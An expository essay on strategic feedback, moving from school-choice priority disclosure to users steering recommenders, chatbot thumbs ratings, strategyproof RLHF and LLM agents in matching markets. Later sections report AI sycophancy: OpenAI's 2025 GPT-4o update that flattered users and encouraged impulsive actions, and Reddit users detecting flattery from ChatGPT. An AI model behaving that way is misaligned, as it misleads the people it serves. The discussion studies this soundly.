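Telling each student her exact place in the priority order also has a drawback, which Artemov and Pan examine in *Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice*. Three students choose in turn between school A, which has one seat and is worth $30, and school B, which has room for everyone and is equally likely to be worth $40 or $10. Without research, everyone prefers A. The first student gains $5 on average by learning her value for B. If she learns it, she leaves A free half the time, so research is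 worth $2.50 on average to the second student. If she doesn't, she takes A, and only B is left for the second student.

One student's research can therefore help the others. Suppose research costs $3. If the students know their exact positions, only the first will do it. If the organiser tells the first two students only that they are in the top two, each values research at $3.75, its average value across the two positions. Both then do it, and the group is better off.

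In the laboratory, however, the 180 participants did best overall when they knew their exact positions and worst when they knew nothing about their positions. Those with less information found it harder to work out how other people's research affected their own chances. Even when Artemov and Pan told participants the exact probability that A would be available, many misjudged what research was worth. Information about chances also confused some families in New York City, which in 2024 began to label each applicant's chances at a programme as high, medium or low.

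Warnings about low chances can also be useful because they can prompt people to research more options. Suppose Ann thinks she has a 90 percent chance of getting into one of the schools on her list. Researching another school costs 1 and has a 50 percent chance of revealing a gain of 4 over her fallback. She would need that school only 10 percent of the time, so the research is worth 0.2, less than it costs, and she stops. If the organiser warns her that her real chance is 30 percent, she would need the extra school 70 percent of the time. The research is now worth 1.4, so she does it and may add the school to her list.

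Arteaga, Kapor, Neilson and Zimmerman (2022) studied personalised feedback of this kind in centralised school choice. According to Artemov and Pan, they showed that it can improve both applicants' search and their applications. Hakimov and colleagues describe a field experiment in Ghana in which applicants changed their applications after receiving extensive information, including their admission chances. It is unclear which part of the information caused the change.

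Telling people that their odds are poor can also lead them to rank schools lower because they are unlikely to get in. An organiser who warns an applicant that her list is risky should therefore tell her to add schools below those already on it, and to keep the existing schools in the same order unless she learns something new about them.

### When a changed list is not a corrected lie

The difficulty of discovering one's preferences can't explain all the misreports in earlier studies. Israeli applicants didn't need to visit a programme to know that they would rather attend it with a scholarship than without one. Participants with assigned preferences could read their values from a table. Discovery is a more plausible explanation when researchers compare a person's list with what that person says at another time. For example, Chilean applicants who named a favourite programme in a survey may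 have known little about it.

Hakimov and colleagues cite a 2018 study of New York City's high school match by Yusuke Narita, who found that a considerable share of students applied again after getting their first choice, and that the revised choices were more closely tied to families' own circumstances, such as distance and language. If a family had learned more between the two applications, both lists were honest, but a researcher who took the second list as the truth would call the first a misreport.

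Such a family needed better information about the schools before the deadline, or a chance to revise their list after it. Explaining strategyproofness to them would do little good, since they had already followed the advice. A stronger incentive to be honest wouldn't help much either, because they weren't hiding anything.

To find out whether families are undecided or unsure that honesty is safe, a school district could randomly assign some to a guided school visit and others to a short explanation of why honesty is safe. If the visits change many lists and the explanation changes few, most families are still making up their minds. The visits should not include hints about admission chances, because those hints could change lists for strategic reasons.

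Late revisions are hard to act on if the seats are already taken. A student who discovers in May that she prefers another school can move only if it has room or someone there wants to leave. Early offers and early information about chances of admission partly prevent this by prompting families to do their research while places are still open.

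## People who shape what a learning system infers about them

A school match uses a family's list once, to assign one place, but a recommender like Spotify's or TikTok's keeps using people's reactions to decide what to show them later. Many AI systems also learn from what their users do. Most of these systems are not strategyproof, so a person may do better by giving strategic feedback than by reacting honestly. Strategic feedback means likes, ratings or other behaviour chosen at least partly for its effect on what the system will do later.

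### When to skip a song you like

Suppose a music app plays Ann a guilty-pleasure pop song that is worth 3 to her. If she listens to the end, she expects the next ten songs to be similar, but worth only 1 each. If she skips it, she expects her usual mix, worth 2 each. Listening is then worth 3 + 10 = 13 and skipping is worth 20. With n songs still to come, listening is worth 3 + n and skipping is worth 2n, so she should skip if she expects to hear more than three songs after this one. She should listen if she expects to hear fewer, for example because she is about to leave for work.

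Her best choice also depends on what the app learns from. If it learns only from likes, she can listen to the song without clicking "like" and keep her usual mix.

| What Ann does | Value if the app learns from listening time | Value if the app learns only from likes |
|---|---|---|
| Listens and clicks "like" | 13 | 13 |
| Listens without clicking | 13 | 23 |
| Skips the song | 20 | 20 |

Ann usually doesn't know which column she is in. If she listens because she wrongly believes that only likes count, she gets ten songs she doesn't much want. Under deferred acceptance she could safely ignore such questions, but here a wrong belief about the rules leaves her worse off even if she reasons perfectly.

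It is also unclear what an honest reaction would be. Ann's skip misreports her opinion of the song, which she likes, but accurately conveys what she wants from the next ten. The app has to use this one signal both to infer her opinion of the song and to choose what to play next.

### The music player

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether people behave like Ann. They compared a naive user, who does whatever she enjoys most at the moment, with a strategic user, who tries to maximise her total enjoyment over time. Only the strategic user's behaviour should depend on how she thinks the algorithm works and on whether any recommendations will follow.

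The researchers built a music player and recruited 750 people online. They analysed data from 657, excluding people who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved extremely unusually. Each person listened to songs in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart them.

Before the first session, the researchers told half of the participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end. They told the other half that the study would measure what music the general population likes. Everyone then used the player as they would use Spotify or Pandora. Before the second session, the researchers told one group that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to time spent on each song. A third group got no new information. In fact the player chose songs at random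 throughout, so differences in behaviour could not come from differences in the recommendations.

Participants who believed that likes mattered liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, and those who believed that listening time mattered liked or disliked 6.4. (The paper's summary gives the ratio as 1.9, but these averages give about 1.8.) The first group gave about three more likes and dislikes per person than the group that got no new information, and the second gave about three fewer.

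Expecting recommendations also led participants to give 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skip 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds, click 6.9 more times on controls such as "pause" and "back", and spend less time on each song. We would expect this from people who give up some enjoyment now to show the algorithm more of their tastes.

The participants may instead have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Someone who hears that likes matter may click "like" to be helpful. Cen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that this explains their results:

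- Each participant saw only one description of the study's purpose, and it did not mention which actions the algorithm tracked. Yet that description affected every kind of behaviour they measured.
- Some of the changes were in actions that the instructions had not mentioned. The instructions about listening time did not refer to likes, but people who read them used likes less.
- Younger and older participants responded differently to the prospect of recommendations. Those under 35 made 5.6 more quick skips, compared with 1.3 more among older participants, who tended to use the like and dislike buttons more instead.

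The first reason is the most persuasive. The second is weaker, because someone who hears that listening time matters more can infer that likes matter less, and may be trying to help by acting on that. The third depends mainly on the difference in quick skips, since the other age differences could be due to chance.

If people changed how they used likes to get better recommendations, the information about the algorithm should have mattered more to those who expected recommendations. Cen and colleagues found no clear sign of this, which fits the strategic account less well. They suggest that participants already believed likes were the best way to influence a music app and used them more whatever the instructions emphasised. Another possibility is that people adapt to whatever signal they think someone will read, even if they get nothing in return. Their feedback would still depend on their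 beliefs about the algorithm, but not always because they were planning ahead.

Because the songs were random, the experiment also can't show whether steering a recommender works. Some people may give up songs they like and get nothing in return.

### What users say they do

After the sessions, Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they ever tried to "talk" to their algorithms or "hide" things from them. One participant who wanted more punk music had given a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, explaining that "sometimes you gotta play along with the algorithm". Others withheld likes from songs they enjoyed so that one artist would not take over their feed. Some used private browsing or kept several YouTube accounts so that a link from a friend would not affect their recommendations. One gave likes to things they disliked, to stay unpredictable.

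About 47 percent of the answers described clear strategic behaviour, 28 percent described none and the rest were ambiguous. These figures are rough because ChatGPT sorted the answers in ten separate sessions and the share it counted as strategic varied between them, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question also gave examples of strategic behaviour, which may have encouraged people to report some.

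A later survey used fixed answers instead. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 598 people about Netflix and TikTok as part of a project on how well AI models can imitate individuals. The table shows the people's answers, not the models'.

| | TikTok (234 users) | Netflix (392 users) |
|---|---|---|
| Think the platform uses their past interactions to recommend content | 90% | 93% |
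| Give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to get more or less of similar content | 53% | 54% |
| React to unwanted content by scrolling past faster than they otherwise would, or by changing how they treat other content | 51% | 31% |
| Watch or "like" content they don't particularly like, to be polite or support its creator | 11% | 7% |

Nearly everyone knew that the platforms learn from behaviour, but only about half said they used the thumbs with that in mind. Even these users may not have misreported anything, because the survey counts a viewer as strategic if she honestly gives a thumbs-up to a film she enjoyed in order to get more like it. The third row is closer to Ann's case, because those users say they change what would otherwise be simple reactions. The fourth row shows a different reason for false feedback, since a person who clicks "like" on a friend's dull video may not be thinking about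 her own feed.

Some users try to change what other people see. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes earlier research in which TikTok users changed whom they followed and what they shared, both to make their own feeds fit their identities and to resist what they saw as the suppression of marginalised groups. An analyst who treats those shares as evidence of personal taste would misread them.

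### Teaching an AI to be fair

People also change their behaviour when they have much less to gain. Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool of Washington University in St. Louis studied this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, but people often reject offers they consider unfair.

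*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) reports two experiments. In the first, 213 people responded to 24 proposals for splitting $10. Each proposal offered the responder between $1 and $6, and half of the proposals came from an AI and half from other participants. The researchers told 110 of the responders that their choices would train an AI, which they would meet in a later session, and told the other 103 nothing about training.

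Responders who thought they were training an AI rejected more of the offers of $1 to $3, but not detectably more of the offers of $4 to $6. Whether the proposal came from an AI or a person also made no detectable difference.

A responder who is training an AI might reject unfair offers out of self-interest, since an AI that learns to make fair offers would pay her more next time. The second experiment therefore added a group whose AI would make offers only to other people. That group rejected unfair offers about as often as the people who expected to meet the AI themselves, and both groups rejected more than the people who were not training an AI.

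| Group, compared with people not training an AI | Approximate drop in acceptance of unfair offers, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| First experiment: will meet the AI | 0.4 |
| Second experiment: will meet the AI | 0.6 |
| Second experiment: only others will meet the AI | 0.7 |

These sizes follow from the reported test statistics and the number of people in each group. By the usual standards of psychology, they are small to medium in the first experiment and medium to large in the second. But the researchers paid responders only 5 percent of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting an unfair offer cost at most 15 cents, and only if that round was chosen. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might be less generous teachers if more money were at stake.

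The change also outlasted the training. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024), Treiman and colleagues report five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU. They invited people back to play and told them that their choices would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before still rejected more unfair offers. The researchers conclude that the behaviour had become a habit, although some people may have wanted to be consistent with their earlier choices.

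If people keep behaving differently after they stop training a system, it is harder to find out what they would normally do. A developer can't necessarily find out by telling them that the training is over and asking again.

### A wish to teach

Unlike many misreports under strategyproof rules, these choices don't seem to come from misunderstanding. Someone who turns down $2 in the ultimatum game knows that she is giving up $2. The groups differed mainly in what they believed would happen to their answers. People seem to have been setting an example, as a father might wait for the green light when his children are with him. If so, a clearer explanation of the game wouldn't change their choices.

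It is less certain how much participants thought about what they were teaching the AI. The researchers did not ask them about their motives. Kool said in WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* that the experiment may just have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers, and that participants "may not really be thinking about the future consequences". WashU's *TRIADS-funded group studies how AI changes human behavior* describes another version, in which the researchers told people that nobody in the study would meet the AI they were training. The results were very similar, even though these people had little reason to teach the AI anything.

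The instructions may also have contributed. In every round, people in the training groups saw a picture of a webcam and a reminder that the AI was learning, while the others saw no webcam. Feeling watched could make people stricter about fairness even if they didn't want to teach the AI anything.

In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) tried to separate intuition from calculation by changing the AI's role. Some participants trained an AI to respond to proposals, which in a later session would come either from them or from other people. For a participant who will face the AI herself, this reverses the selfish incentive. If she accepts $2 out of $10, she earns $2 and also teaches the AI to accept $2, so she can later offer it $2 and keep $8. If she rejects the offer, she gives up the $2 and teaches the AI to reject low offers, including hers.

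Across three experiments, participants still rejected unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people rely more on intuition than on deliberation when they train an AI. The result is evidence that participants were not trying to maximise their earnings. It is weaker evidence that they were not deliberately teaching the AI, because someone who has thought carefully about it might want an AI to refuse unfair treatment, even when she will make the offers herself.

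A sharper test would vary what people believe about how the AI learns. In the 2023 experiments, the researchers did not explain how the AI would use the choices, so participants had to guess. A new experiment could tell one group that the AI will copy their decisions and another that it will learn only how quickly they respond. If people are trying to teach the AI fairness, the second group should have little reason to reject extra offers. If the mere mention of AI or a webcam makes people stricter, both groups should behave alike.

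Some people want to teach a learning system harmful behavior. Treiman and colleagues recall Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that learned from its conversations. Users deliberately taught it to produce racist, sexist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours.

### Who bears the cost of steering

If most users give strategic feedback, the effects depend on how the system uses one person's feedback to learn about others. Andreas Haupt, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Chara Podimata modelled users who know that a recommender will use their early choices to infer what kind of person they are. According to Cen and colleagues, the model predicts that users will exaggerate how they differ from people with other tastes, and that this particularly affects minorities.

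Suppose that 90 of 100 users prefer pop and 10 prefer folk, though the folk fans like pop too. All 10 folk fans play a certain folk song, but so do 18 of the pop fans, so the system should still predict that someone who plays it prefers pop. Now suppose the folk fans also skip a pop hit, which only one in ten of those 18 pop fans would skip. The people who do both are 10 folk fans and about two pop fans, so the system predicts that they prefer folk.

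The folk fans have to give up a pop song they would have enjoyed to get the recommendations they want, while the pop fans get theirs by default. The system also wrongly learns that people who like folk dislike pop.

Platforms can suffer as well. In 2023, Cen and co-authors modeled the user and the platform as players in a repeated game and identified conditions under which strategic users mislead the platform and end up worse off themselves. In their later paper, Cen and colleagues give the example of a company that tries a new algorithm and sees clicks increase. The company would normally conclude that people prefer the new algorithm, but users may like its suggestions less and be clicking more to correct it. Boston's officials faced a similar problem when they counted how many families got the school they had listed first.

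Even a user who knows how to steer the recommendations may not find it worth the effort. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models people who decide sensibly whether to open something but can't control how long they then spend on it. The platform aims to maximise that time. Suppose tempting videos hold Ann for 30 minutes on average and useful ones for 10, and she opens every useful video she sees. The platform will recommend useful videos only if she opens fewer than one in three of the tempting ones, because otherwise the tempting ones yield at least 10 minutes per recommendation.

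Each time Ann refuses a tempting video, she gives up the pleasure of watching it, and the benefit comes later. Shirali proves that users who look further ahead than a critical time horizon can steer the algorithm towards what they want, while others end up following the algorithm's objective. The horizon can be long, but it gets much shorter if users can show their lack of interest through a small inconvenience, such as an extra click that brings them no other benefit. The model assumes that the algorithm already has accurate information about users' strategies, which may make steering look easier than it is.

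### Steering a chatbot

Shirali applies the same reasoning to chatbots. An engineer may want one quick answer from a chatbot that charges for each request, and someone in distress may keep talking to a therapy chatbot that comforts her but delays her progress. In both cases, conversation length is a poor measure of what the user wanted.

Some users already try to counter what a chatbot infers about them. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, searched a Reddit forum about ChatGPT for words related to sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users or agree with them too readily. They collected 3,600 posts from the second half of 2025 and about 140,000 comments. Users described asking the chatbot to adopt a persona, or wording their requests in ways they thought would reduce flattery. Some pretended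 to be a different person to see whether the answer changed. One deliberately proposed bad business ideas and found that ChatGPT supported them anyway.

These messages are false or misleading as evidence about the user, but people send them to get a more honest answer. A system that stored them as facts might infer that the user believed in the bad business idea. Noshin and colleagues found that other users, dealing with trauma, poor mental health or isolation, often wanted affirmation for emotional support, so a developer can't assume that everyone who gets a flattering answer would prefer a critical one.

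We can't tell from the posts how common these tactics are, because the researchers searched for discussions of flattery and people who post about ChatGPT are probably more interested in how it works than most users. The posts are also mainly about attempts to influence the current conversation, where a user can reword her request and see at once whether the answer improves. Someone who rates an answer in the hope of changing a future model can't check the effect so quickly, and may keep acting on a mistaken belief about how the company uses her rating.

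## What this means for asking AI users what they want

Suppose Ann asks a chatbot to check her plan for a café. It correctly warns her that the rent is too high for the number of customers she expects, but the answer is 900 words long. She clicks thumbs-down because she wants shorter answers. Her click might change the answers she gets later, count toward a statistic about answer quality, or help train the model that everyone uses. Whether an honest rating serves her depends on which of these happens, and she usually can't tell.

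*Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) reports on a joint project with eBay that inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features. Thirty-two of them asked users for feedback. Most did not indicate whether a rating would train the model for everyone or only adjust results for the person who gave it. When companies gave notice, users usually saw it only after clicking thumbs up or down, and in some cases the company had already received the vote.

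### What the developers disclose

OpenAI may train on an entire conversation if the user gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, even if they have opted out of training, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores a rated conversation for up to five years and removes the link to the user's ID. It may use the conversation for analysis, research and training, but doesn't combine it with the user's other conversations. In the business version of that page, Anthropic promises not to train on customers' conversations unless they allow it, but clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down counts as permission. Owners of team accounts can turn off the rating buttons.

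Ann can therefore find out that her click may help train a shared model, but neither company promises on these pages that clicking will shorten her own later answers. OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's memory settings for personalisation separate from the settings for model improvement.

Privacy may also give her a good reason not to rate the answer. If she opted out of training because her café plan is confidential, a rating could still send the plan to OpenAI's training data. A missing thumbs-down therefore doesn't show that she was satisfied.

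### Whether an honest rating serves Ann

Start with the case where the click changes only her own answers. The system has to guess what she disliked. Suppose it makes her next ten answers shorter if it guesses correctly, which is worth 1 to her each time. If it wrongly decides that she dislikes criticism, it makes them less frank, which costs her 2 each time. If q is the chance of a correct guess, the click is worth

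10q − 20(1 − q) = 30q − 20.

An honest thumbs-down helps her only if q is above two-thirds. Otherwise she is better off not rating the answer, or clicking thumbs-up even though she found it too long.

Now suppose the company is comparing a new version of the chatbot with the old one and will keep whichever gets the larger share of thumbs-up. Ann, who is using the new version, finds this answer too long, but the old version's answers were even longer. An honest thumbs-down would count against the version she prefers. But with 10,000 ratings, hers moves the share by only a hundredth of a percentage point, so she has little reason to rate strategically, or to rate at all.

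If the company trains a shared model on the ratings, Ann may gain influence by exaggerating. She could click thumbs-down on every long answer, even when she needed the detail. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved that two existing training methods designed for people with conflicting preferences are not strategyproof. For one method, they constructed a case where a single person who disagrees with everyone else can ruin the result for the group by exaggerating a preference about something nobody cares about. Ann would have far less power among millions of users, but a coordinated group might have more.

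| What the click does | Does honesty serve Ann? | What the form could truthfully tell her |
|---|---|---|
| Changes her own later answers | Yes, if the system understands what she disliked | "This will make your later answers shorter. It won't affect other users." |
| Enters a statistic used to compare versions | Not always, and one rating has almost no effect | "We count ratings when we compare versions. This won't change your own answers." |
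| Trains the model everyone uses | Not always, and exaggerating may have more influence | "We may use this rating and the whole conversation to train models for everyone." |

These statements are truthful only if the company uses the click for nothing else. If it uses the click in several ways, the form has to mention them all.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Some expert testers felt that the new model's behaviour was slightly off, but a small trial that used thumbs as one measure suggested that users liked it. OpenAI released the model, which flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and began withdrawing it three days later. The company believes that several changes contributed to the problem and that user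 feedback probably made it worse.

The users may have rated the model honestly. A person can enjoy an agreeable answer today without wanting an assistant that always agrees. Using thumbs ratings both to train the model and to test it also weakened the trial as a check, because a model trained to earn thumbs-ups should earn more of them whether or not it has become more helpful.

### Choices, written instructions and surveys

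Companies also ask users to choose between two answers. If Ann keeps the answer she picks and the company uses her choice for nothing else, honesty is her dominant strategy, because she is choosing from a menu of two. If her choice also trains a shared model, she has the same reasons to exaggerate as before.

The developer must also interpret her choice. A common model assumes that if answer A is worth a to her and answer B is worth b, she picks A with probability

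eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ).

A one-point advantage then gives A a 73 percent chance. But Ann might judge each answer by how pleasant it is to read or by how much it helps her reach a workable café plan, and the formula doesn't specify which of these a and b measure.

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested whether raters can learn to judge the way a developer's model assumes they do. Participants compared routes taken by a delivery vehicle in a simple grid game. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained a point for each coin and earned 50 for reaching its goal. One model assumed that people prefer the route that has collected more points so far, while another assumed that they prefer the route with the better decisions, even if those decisions have not yet earned points.

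Training people to use either standard made their choices fit the corresponding model better, and rewording the question helped in some settings. But when people learned the decision standard in one game and then rated routes in another, they followed it no more closely than untrained people did. They also reported more difficulty concentrating than people who had learned to count points. A computer learned to play the game comparatively poorly from the choices of people trained to count points, even though those choices fit the developer's model better.

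The researchers taught participants the scoring rule, so participants did not have to work out what they wanted, and the task did not involve a chatbot. Training ordinary users this way is also risky, because Ann might learn to give answers that suit the developer's formula without telling the developer what she wants.

A written standing preference avoids some of the guesswork. Ann could write, "Keep answers under 200 words, but don't soften criticism." Honesty serves her if the assistant follows the instruction as she means it. If she expects it to ignore mild requests, she may ask for one-sentence answers instead, and get useless answers if it obeys. She may also find 200 words too short when she needs help with a lease.

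A company that surveys users about how its AI should behave has to combine their answers. Suppose five people say how blunt a chatbot should be on a scale from 0 to 10. Ann wants 8, and the others want 2, 4, 5 and 6. If the company uses the average, the result is 5, and Ann can raise it to 5.4 by claiming to want 10. If it uses the median, the result is 5 whether she says 8 or 10, and saying 3 would lower it to 4, which she likes less. The company could then truthfully tell her that exaggerating won't move the result towards her preference. Gonczarowski and colleagues' menu description made people more honest in a median vote, so surveys that use the median may be the easiest place to apply the earlier research.

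Protecting honesty is harder when a company has to choose among complete ways for an AI to behave. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, a strategyproof method must in effect either follow one person or choose between two fixed options. With ten people, such a method may in the worst case achieve only a tenth of the best possible average benefit. They propose a method based on medians that is nearly strategyproof and performs well with enough people and data. One of its assumptions is that the system can adjust each feature of its behaviour independently, so that making it blunter doesn't also make it longer-winded.

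### Tell people only what is true

An AI company has to adapt a school district's advice to report true preferences. It can tell Ann that honesty is best for her when she is choosing an answer to keep, or when a survey uses the median as described above. For most ratings, it can ask her to be honest because accurate ratings help the company, but it shouldn't promise that honesty will benefit her.

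Advice from the organisers made students more honest in Guillen and Hakimov's classroom trial, but that procedure was strategyproof, meaning no student could gain by misreporting, and each student had an essay topic at stake. Nobody seems to have tested whether AI users trust a company more when it tells them honesty is their best strategy only where that is true.

The company may get fewer ratings if it describes their use accurately, because people who learn that their own answers won't change have little reason to click. Frik and colleagues recommend that feedback forms emphasise benefits to the user, such as better recommendations. That makes sense for personalisation, but it would mislead Ann if her click only counted towards a statistic.

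Another option is to tell users what their reports can and can't change, without explaining the algorithm. *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants* found that a short statement like this improved understanding more than teaching the algorithm did, though it barely changed behaviour. That statement described a rule under which strategising never helps. But telling Ann that her clicks train a shared model might encourage her to use them as votes against long answers, much as people in the music-player experiment used likes more when they were told that likes counted.

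Any such statement must also be short and appear before users click. Frik and colleagues tested a prototype form with 13 eBay users, who generally found its privacy notice clear, but some said they probably wouldn't read it in real life.

### Ask one concrete question and show the result

After a thumbs-down, the chatbot could ask Ann whether the answer was too long, too critical or wrong. In the earlier example, raising the chance of a correct guess from 50 to 90 percent would change the value of her click from −5 to 7. Frik and colleagues' participants mostly liked ready-made options, but they disagreed about whether the thumbs referred to the latest output or the whole feature, so the chatbot should specify what it is asking about.

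Results from clock auctions and pick-again procedures give some support for asking one thing at a time, but the participants knew exactly what they could win. No experiment appears to have compared thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings with specific questions among chatbot users whose true preferences the researchers knew. Each extra question also takes time, and the list of options can influence what people report. Frik and colleagues warn that users may not think to report bias or harm if the form doesn't mention it.

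The chatbot could also show Ann the effect of her report before she confirms it. It might cut the café answer to 200 words and ask whether she wants answers like this from now on. She could then see whether the short answer still warned her about the rent. Live feedback like this worked best in Brown and colleagues' rationing experiment, though few people used that version.

*Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explored a similar idea with a mock-up of TikTok. Sliders let users set how much the system relied on five kinds of data, such as searches or friends' activity. An icon on each video showed which kind had mattered most, and a diary linked users' actions to later changes in their recommendations. In interviews, 19 participants described how these features could help them understand the effects of their actions. Because the mock-up was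 a simulation, the study doesn't show whether people could use the controls to get a feed they liked better.

A preview takes extra computing, and Ann has to make another decision. It also can't show her how one click will affect a model the company trains months later. Even for her own answers, she sees only one example, and a flattering answer may look good in a preview for the same reason users gave such answers a thumbs-up in OpenAI's trial.

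### Let people check the claim and change their minds

Some users notice when their feedback has no effect. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 34 people rated an assistant's behaviour in ten everyday scenes. The assistant adapted to one group's ratings, ignored another group's, and took account of a third group's only every other time. Several people whose ratings were ignored said that their ratings didn't seem to change anything. Several in the third group could tell which sessions reflected their feedback.

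The groups were small, and Xuan and colleagues treat the results as descriptive. People who notice a change also can't be sure that their own rating caused it, and Ann can't tell whether her click entered a training set. Research on credible mechanisms suggests that a promise is more reliable when someone would notice if it were broken, so outside auditors could trace a sample of ratings through the company's records. No one has tested whether this would make users more honest. A privacy switch alone may not reassure everyone, since a few of the eBay users doubted that a switch to withhold their ID would work.

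Such checks may reduce privacy. To show Ann what happened to her rating, a company has to keep some link between the rating and her. Anthropic removes the link to her user ID before it uses the feedback, which protects her privacy but makes such checks harder.

The same link would help if Ann changed her mind. After a month of running the café, she might decide that the long answer was worth reading. *Constraining Participation* (2024), which includes a survey of 526 ChatGPT users from May 2023, reports that users could not modify feedback after submitting it. Frik and colleagues' newer prototype offered an "Unsend" link for six seconds, which is long enough to undo a slip but too short to learn whether the advice was good. Many participants didn't notice the link until the researchers pointed it out.

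Ann can rewrite a standing preference at any time, and a company can recalculate a statistic. Removing one rating's influence from a trained model is much harder, so a company might wait a few weeks before training on new ratings. Waiting would make its data slightly older and require it to store the link for longer. The evidence that people revise their preferences as they learn comes mostly from choices about schools and universities, and few users may bother to revisit a thumbs-down. A company could find out whether users would change their ratings by showing them some of their old ones after they have had time to act on the answers.

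### When an AI reports for the user

Ann could also have an AI agent report her preferences. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested two language models from 2025, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in simulated matches for jobs, high schools and nurseries. The prompts described the procedures but didn't mention that honesty was a dominant strategy. The table compares the agents with people in similar markets.

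| Procedure | Honest reports by people | Honest reports by AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | About 55% | 95% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | About 70% | 87% |

The agents were also honest 99 to 100 percent of the time under serial dictatorship. They often misreported under immediate acceptance, and in many cases those that misreported got a better place. Unlike the people in the table, they were more honest under ordinary deferred acceptance than under the adjusted version, which is not strategyproof.

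The agents still made mistakes. Under top trading cycles, which is strategyproof, Gemini's honesty rate was mostly between 70 and 90 percent. The wording of the task also made a difference. Across all the procedures, the agents were honest 58 percent of the time when the prompt was about jobs and 62 percent when it was about schools or nurseries. Some agents mentioned dominant strategies by name in their reasoning, so they may have been drawing on published research about these procedures. That research would help them less with an unfamiliar rating form.

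Hoshino and colleagues gave each agent a complete list of preferences, but Ann's agent would first have to find out what she wants, and it could make the same mistakes as a rating system. Xuan and colleagues' assistant, for instance, treats an ignored suggestion as a sign of dislike, though they acknowledge the user may just be distracted. A conversation might work better. Some of the eBay users wanted to report serious problems directly to the chatbot because they expected it to ask follow-up questions. But a chatbot that is too agreeable might accept Ann's first vague complaint, or lead her towards an answer.

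A good test would pay people according to the length and frankness of the answers they later receive, so researchers would know what each person should want. Some participants would rate answers with a thumbs up or down, some would write an instruction, and others would talk to an agent that reported for them. Researchers could then see whether a false report came from the person or the agent.

If agents do learn to report well, companies will have more reason to choose rules that reward honesty. An agent acting in Ann's interest might find that rejecting every long answer gets her shorter ones, and it could keep doing so thousands of times.

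### Clear rules and people who game them

Clearer rules would also help people who want to manipulate a system. If a company announces that thumbs-down clicks train its next model, an organised group knows what to target. The music-player experiment suggests that ordinary users would change their behaviour too, so the company might get less natural feedback than if it had told them nothing.

The risk of misreporting depends on what the rating changes. If Ann's rating affects only the answers she receives, she gains nothing by deceiving the system once she can tell it directly what she wants. Nobody else loses if she experiments with the settings.

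The objection is stronger for shared models, but secrecy mainly keeps casual users uninformed, because a determined group can share information and test what works, as the Boston parents' group did with school lists. A company can tell everyone what their ratings are for without publishing how it detects fake accounts or how much weight it gives each signal. It can also limit what any one person gains by exaggerating, for example by using medians where they suit the question. OpenAI and Anthropic already disclose on their help pages that ratings may be used to train their models, so a short notice beside the rating buttons would tell manipulators little they couldn't already look up.
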